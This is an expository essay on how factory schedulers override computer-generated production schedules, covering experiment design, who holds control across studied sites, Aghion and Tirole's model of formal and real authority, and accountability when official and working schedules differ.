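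Rare disasters are a reason to be cautious about removing human review. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall in *Believing in Analytics* that automatic pricing once led to a textbook priced at $23 million, and that another error put thousands of products on sale for a penny, costing small sellers up to £100,000. If reviewing a factory's schedule costs $50 a day and prevents one $100,000 mistake every 2,000 working days, it breaks even. At 250 working days a year, that is one mistake every eight years, so a six-month experiment would probably measure only the cost of the review.

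### What a factory experiment would take

In 2006, McKay and Wiers themselves called the research on human schedulers "too meager" for general, predictive quantitative conclusions. At best, they wrote, most of it was descriptive and offered some insights for practice, and at worst it was anecdotal and had no scientific value. They added that the existing studies support one another and show general patterns, such as the importance of solving problems. But the studies agree mostly on what schedulers do, and that agreement doesn't show that the schedulers' changes improve the schedules.

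Older research does not settle whether manual changes improve results. Sanderson, who reviewed 25 years of it in 1989, found studies scattered across many journals and often carried out in isolation. According to McKay and Wiers, the results were hard to generalize because researchers had used such varied tasks and methods and had repeated so few of the studies. Most field studies before 1990 also looked at highly experienced schedulers who had very little computer support, and so had few computer-made schedules to override. Even in 1989, Sanderson considered it out of date to pit people against algorithms, because their strengths seemed to complement each other. A plant that combines the two still needs to know which of the scheduler's changes to accept.

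An experiment could test whether manual changes improve results at one plant. Each morning the scheduler would prepare changes to the computer's schedule, and a random draw would decide whether the plant used the changed or the original version. The draw would have to exclude changes made for safety and changes that fix an impossible schedule, such as one that includes a job whose material is missing. The experiment would therefore test only changes that reflect a preference.

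It would take a long time. A common rule of thumb for the number of days needed in each group is

days = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²,

which gives about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. Suppose the number of late orders a day has a standard deviation of 5, and the scheduler's changes prevent one late order a day on average. The experiment then needs 400 days in each group, or more than three years of production. By then the plant would probably have new machines and products, and perhaps a new scheduler. Drawing lots for whole weeks would catch more of the delayed harm that Wiers found, but it would not shorten the experiment, and would lengthen it if bad days tend to come in a row.

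If the changes prevented two late orders a day, 100 days in each group would be enough, and a plant could finish within a year. Several similar plants could also run the experiment together and get an average for all their schedulers sooner. But Wiers found differences among four people in one company, so each plant would have reason to doubt that the average applied to its own scheduler.

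## Who decides what the factory makes

Such an experiment would require someone with the authority to tell the scheduler to use the computer's original schedule on half of the days. In most of the factories studied, it is unclear who had that authority, because researchers recorded what schedulers changed more carefully than who allowed the changes.

| Site | Who or what drafted the schedule | Who could change it | Who approved it | Who carried it out | What people changed |
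|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board factory | The scheduler, within quantities set by planners | The scheduler | Not reported | The production line | Sequence, capacity, demand and set-ups |
| Job shop in the nine-year study | A program with decision rules | The scheduler | Not reported, but three levels of management read or used the plans | The shop floor | About 30% of the daily reports, some only slightly |
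| Site where schedulers deleted the plan | Unnamed software | The schedulers | Not reported | Not reported | The whole plan, every morning |
| Truck manufacturer | Not reported | Four schedulers | Not reported | Their production units | Varied from one scheduler to another |
| Four companies in the Nottingham studies | In most cases, an information system or a program that releases jobs | Seven schedulers | Not reported | The shop floor | Mainly the arrangements for carrying out the plan |
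| Chemical plant near Washington, D.C. | One scheduler, with a program that displayed stocks | The scheduler | A committee of plant managers | Four production lines | No computer-made schedule to change |
| European chemical corporation | Schedulers, with programs that tracked orders and stocks | The schedulers, sometimes with the consent of sales staff | Not reported | Plants elsewhere | Existing schedules, several times a day |
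| German conveyor line | The workers who serviced the line | The same workers | Not reported | The same workers | No computer-made schedule to change |
| German sites of a multinational | A search algorithm | Production planners | Not reported | The plants | The order of jobs, every day |
| Manufacturer that gave up spreadsheets | An optimizer | Planners | Planners chose among several plans | Plants on several continents | Requirements in the model, such as a minimum purchase |

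Only the last two sites definitely had a program that searched for good schedules, and only the plant near Washington had a clear approval step.

There is good evidence from several sites that schedulers routinely changed plans. If they needed no permission to do so, they controlled the plan, but the evidence for that is much weaker because the accounts mostly don't cover permission. A manager may have told the scheduler years ago to move anything except export orders, and a visiting researcher would then see changes that nobody approved that day. Even a scheduler who controlled the plan would control production only to the extent that the plan specified it and people followed the plan.

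### Four types of control

The *Handbook of Production Scheduling* describes four types of control in planning, scheduling and dispatching that Wiers identified in his thesis. The examples come from an invented bicycle factory.

| Type of control | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Deciding what to do now, what to do next and how to get out of trouble | A supervisor picks the next frame for the welder |
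| Direct | Passing decisions to the people who carry them out, with nobody in between | The scheduler's list goes straight to the welding supervisor |
| Restricted | Working within limits that a higher level sets | The scheduler can ask for a Saturday shift but can't order one |
| Sustained | Following the work of the level below and stepping in when it departs from the plan | The scheduler hears at noon that welding is two hours behind and postpones the painting |

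Dispatchers have the most detailed control because they deal with the shortest period. Planners, schedulers and dispatchers each have some direct and some restricted control, so the same person can be free in some respects and constrained in others. McKay and Wiers call the four types preliminary and exploratory, but the types are still useful because they replace the question of who is in charge with narrower questions that a researcher can answer by watching. For instance, a scheduler may report to a materials manager in another department and still be the person supervisors ask what to run.

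### How far the scheduler's power reached

The scheduler at the bicycle factory can choose whether to weld the racing frames on Tuesday or Thursday, but can't make 400 city bikes if the planner has accepted orders for 300 city bikes and 100 racing bikes. According to MacCarthy, marketing, production and finance typically agree on deliveries, capacity use and stock levels for the months ahead. Fewer changes are possible as production approaches, and in some of the factories McKay studied, limits set higher up left schedulers only routine decisions.

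The circuit board scheduler tried to influence both capacity and demand, but he often needed somebody else's consent. In Wiers's terms, he was working at the edge of restricted control, and a planner or customer who refused would have stopped him. His case shows that schedulers can influence what a factory makes without controlling it. The plant in the nine-year study is a real exception, because in its assembly area the same person set the limits as planner and had to work within them as scheduler.

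Managers also decide what counts as success, which affected the scheduler's behavior at the circuit board factory. If the bicycle factory judges its scheduler only by the number of set-ups, the scheduler will probably hold the racing frames until there are enough for a large batch, even though nobody ordered the delay. The scheduler directly controls the sequence, but the manager has influenced it by choosing how to judge the scheduler.

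Such measures rarely settle every case, however. Suppose the manager wants few set-ups and few late orders, and the scheduler can keep one order from being late by adding two set-ups. The scheduler has to decide whether that is worthwhile. The manager could remove this discretion by declaring that one late order is as bad as three set-ups, but a factory's goals can change quickly, so a fixed ratio may soon be wrong. Less precise measures leave the scheduler more room to decide what they mean in practice.

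Once a schedule is made, the shop floor may not follow it. On the German conveyor line, the workers chose the order of the molds, so they had detailed control, not a scheduler. Elsewhere the shop floor's freedom was in dispute, as in the APS projects that Wiers compared. *Variation in success of implementation of a decision support/finite scheduling system* (Schmahl, 1996) describes a defense contractor's large machine shop that introduced software to schedule work within capacity limits. The project succeeded overall, but use and benefit varied significantly across the shop. Some supervisors may have ignored the system, though differences in the work or the data could also explain the variation.

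MacCarthy summarizes two studies from 2001 in which people on the factory floor helped plan production, formally or informally. Harvey studied production supervisors at twelve small and medium-sized companies that made goods to order. The supervisors' functions differed considerably even where the companies seemed alike, and informal planning was important in making the formal system work. Slomp studied flexible manufacturing systems, groups of automated machines that can make many different parts, and presented several ways for the team running such a system to divide planning, scheduling and sequencing among its members. If the team does its own scheduling, an operator who changes the sequence isn't departing from a schedule set by someone outside the team.

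Where there is a separate scheduler, sustained control is a partial answer. McKay and Wiers write that a scheduler in the plant seeks out or receives news of how the work is going, rather than just issuing a plan and checking on it the next day. If a welder runs a city frame before a racing frame, the welder has decided the next job, but the scheduler still decides what happens to the painting that depended on the planned sequence. This works only if the scheduler hears about the swap in time. Otherwise, the rest of the schedule still assumes the old sequence.

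Finally, a program may settle most of the schedule before the scheduler sees it. In the nine-year study, schedulers left most of the job shop's daily reports unchanged. According to MacCarthy, when resources fail, human schedulers often try to change the prescribed schedule as little as possible. In the bicycle factory, such a scheduler would move the racing frames from Tuesday to Wednesday without considering whether the following week would suit the factory better, so the program's original choice of Tuesday would still influence the result.

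Accepting a computer's output can also be a decision, if the scheduler has examined it and could have rejected it. A scheduler with 20 minutes to check 40 jobs has 30 seconds for each, which is enough to notice a job on a broken machine but probably not to work out whether another sequence would be better. The schedulers who deleted their software's plan every morning show that software can supply the first plan without influencing the final one, but nothing suggests that they were typical.

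Despite these objections, in factories with a separate scheduler, that person usually had the most control over the order and timing of jobs in the next few days, though people at the machines often made the final decision about which job to run next. Planners had more control over which orders reached the plant and how much capacity there was, so most of what customers would recognize as "what the factory makes" was decided before the scheduler became involved.

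Berglund and Karltun (2007) studied four companies in *Human, technological and organizational aspects influencing the production scheduling process* and reached a similarly divided answer. The outcome of scheduling depended on human capabilities that nobody could automate, technical constraints in production, the available software and the formal organization. It also depended on the scheduler's informal authority. The thesis *Using Tentacles in Planning and Scheduling Work Activities, Roles and Contributions*, based on a sawmill and makers of parquet floors, furniture and houses in Sweden, set out to explain how schedulers affect other employees' work.

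### Formal and real authority

Economists have a theory of how somebody without the official right to decide can still have control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. In a factory, the projects might be possible changes to the week's schedule. When the superior has formal authority, the model works like this:

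1. The manager and the scheduler each make an effort to learn what the changes would bring. The manager succeeds with probability E and the scheduler with probability e.
2. If the manager succeeds, she picks the change she likes best, whatever the scheduler proposes.
3. If only the scheduler succeeds, he proposes his own favorite. The manager accepts it, because she expects some benefit from it and might do worse by choosing blindly.
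4. If neither succeeds, they change nothing, because some of the changes would be very harmful.

The scheduler therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose the manager knows enough on 20% of days (E = 0.2) and the scheduler on 90% (e = 0.9). The manager then decides on 20% of days, the scheduler's proposal goes through on 72%, and the old schedule stands on the remaining 8%. The manager could overrule the scheduler every day, but usually doesn't know enough to want to.

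Whether she should give up her right to overrule the scheduler depends on how closely their aims agree. Suppose her favorite change is worth 100 to her and his favorite is worth 80 to her. If she keeps formal authority, she can expect 0.20 × 100 + 0.72 × 80 = 77.6, not counting the effort she spends. If she gives it to the scheduler, his favorite goes through whenever he is informed, and he adopts hers only when she alone is informed, so she can expect 0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 74.

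But giving up the right to overrule the scheduler also affects how hard he looks for good changes. While the manager keeps that right, his benefit from having his preferred change ready is multiplied by 1 − E, the chance that she is uninformed. If she became informed on 60% of days instead of 20%, this factor would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, halving his reward for investigating. Aghion and Tirole show that delegating formal authority increases the subordinate's initiative. In the example, delegating would be worthwhile if the scheduler then became informed on more than 96% of days.

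The committee near Washington seems to fit the model well, since the scheduler had gathered the data and the managers only reviewed his plan. To confirm this, one would need to know how often the committee sent a schedule back. A low number wouldn't prove that the scheduler had real authority, because he may have left out anything he expected the committee to reject, a kind of self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole warn about. They also suggest finding out whom people court in an organization. The outside requests that Larco and colleagues observed at the European chemical corporation would suggest that its schedulers had real authority, though many callers may only have wanted to know where an order was.

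The doubting manager in the nine-year study fits the model less well, because the model's uninformed superior simply accepts a proposal. His questions could be described as an effort to become informed, and the special reports that the researchers built for him would then have made it easier for him to overrule the scheduler. On this reading, letting managers see more of the schedule can move real authority upward and weaken the scheduler's initiative, which a company should consider before giving every manager access. McKay and Wiers do not report whether the reports had this effect.

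Urgency has the opposite effect. In a version of the model where the superior starts to check only after receiving a proposal, she approves urgent proposals after less investigation. Suppose the scheduler's plan is worth 80 for each hour the machine runs, the machine stands idle while the manager checks the plan, and each hour of checking has a 50% chance of finding a plan worth 100 an hour. Another hour of checking loses 80 and adds an expected 10 to each hour the machine runs afterward, so it is worthwhile only if more than eight hours of running time will remain. The manager should therefore review a plan for the month but approve a plan for one shift without checking it.

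Schedulers also often act before anyone can approve their decisions. Aghion and Tirole call an arrangement contingent delegation when the subordinate needs no prior approval but the superior can stop the work later at some loss. The scheduler who had a two-stage machine taken apart was in roughly this position. Once a second job was running on the spare stage, a manager who objected would have had to interrupt that job and put the machine back together, so only a serious objection would have been worth acting on.

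The model omits several features of factories. A factory can't safely "change nothing" when the old schedule includes a broken machine. The basic model has two people whose choices are always carried out, while a scheduler depends on supervisors, operators and suppliers to carry out the schedule. Some of the power that Berglund and Karltun call informal authority may come from favors and reputation rather than better information. A program also has no career or preferences, so the part of the theory about motives does not apply to it, but the part about information does. A scheduler who has no time to check a computer's schedule will accept it much as an uninformed manager accepts a proposal, and real control then lies with whoever wrote the program's rules and maintains its data.

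### Knowledge, time and permission

To override a computer's schedule effectively, a scheduler normally needs information the software lacks, time to act on it, and permission to change the plan or the problem behind it. The two-stage machine case met all three conditions. Other cases show what happens when one is missing.

The planner who worked to meet an expired minimum order had time and permission but did not know the minimum had expired, so the change served no purpose. Sometimes a planner needs to know that the program's search has missed something, which does not require information that only the planner has. In the test of APEX, anyone with the same data could have found a shorter plan than the program did.

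When time is short, good information arrives too late to use. At the factory with the 6:50 production meeting, a scheduler who learned at 7:15 that a fitter was available would have had to disrupt work already under way. Urgency also keeps managers from checking, so it can give the scheduler more real authority over the plan while making the plan worse.

The knowledgeable schedulers whom management had ordered to follow fixed rules were not allowed to change the plan. To an outsider, a plant like this can look as if its software needs no correction. Schedulers who are allowed to change the plan may still not be allowed to change the orders it has to meet. The scheduler at the European chemical corporation could compare sequences alone, but had to ask a sales representative to delay orders to free capacity. If the representative had refused, the scheduler could only have looked for the best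 sequence for more work than the plant could handle.

A scheduler who has the knowledge, the time and the formal right to change a schedule still has no effect unless someone carries out the change. The discouraged schedulers in McKay's studies, whose plans nobody followed, may have had all three but no real authority. A plant that wants better overrides should find out which of these things is missing before it buys software or trains its schedulers, because training won't help someone who knows what to do but isn't allowed to do it.

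### Accountability when there are two schedules

Formal authority makes it easy to say who is responsible for a schedule, as long as the shop follows the official one. The circuit board factory had four schedules, including a political one that everyone could see. A manager could approve the political schedule without approving, or even knowing, the one that guided the work.

Suppose the bicycle factory's official list puts the racing frames on welding machine 2, but the scheduler doubts a recent repair to that machine and moves them to machine 1 by word of mouth. A month later, a frame cracks. An inspector who relies on the official list will examine machine 2 and may question a welder who never worked on the frame. The scheduler's decision may have been sensible, but for safety and quality, the factory needs to record which machine each job actually ran on, even if it tolerates differences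 between its official and working schedules.

The opposite injustice is making the scheduler answer for decisions made higher up. MacCarthy notes that the responsibility and the accountability a company gives its scheduler may not match, and stresses that schedulers need enough authority to meet their responsibilities. If planners accept orders that need 460 hours of welding in a week with 400 hours available, some work will be late whatever the sequence. If 23 orders are late, and a calculation afterward shows that even the best schedule would have made 15 late, the scheduler can be responsible for at most eight. Even blaming the scheduler for eight is harsh, because the calculation uses breakdowns and deliveries that nobody could have known about when the week began.

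A similar problem arises in law when a company harms outsiders. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for basing liability on real as well as formal authority. On that view, a parent company or a director should bear more liability when there are fewer activities or subordinates to oversee, because closer oversight was possible. By the same reasoning, a manager with one scheduler has less excuse for approving a bad plan without reading it than a manager with ten.

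A log of who changed the schedule, and when, would help to assign responsibility. But a scheduler who expects punishment for every recorded change has a reason to make changes by word of mouth instead. Aghion and Tirole's model gives a more general reason for secrecy. A subordinate whom the boss can overrule will share information that helps her investigate only if her favorite choice would give him a large enough fraction of the benefit he would get from his own. That fraction must exceed the probability that he is informed, so if he is informed 90% of the time, her choice must give him more than 90% of that benefit. If he has the formal right to decide, sharing can't hurt him in the basic model, because she can't use the information to overrule him.

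This is a reason to make official some of the authority schedulers already have. The bicycle factory could let its scheduler set the order of jobs for the next three days without approval, but require a planner's agreement for any change that moves a promised delivery date. The log would then record decisions the scheduler had a right to make, and could leave out private reasons, such as a worker's health.
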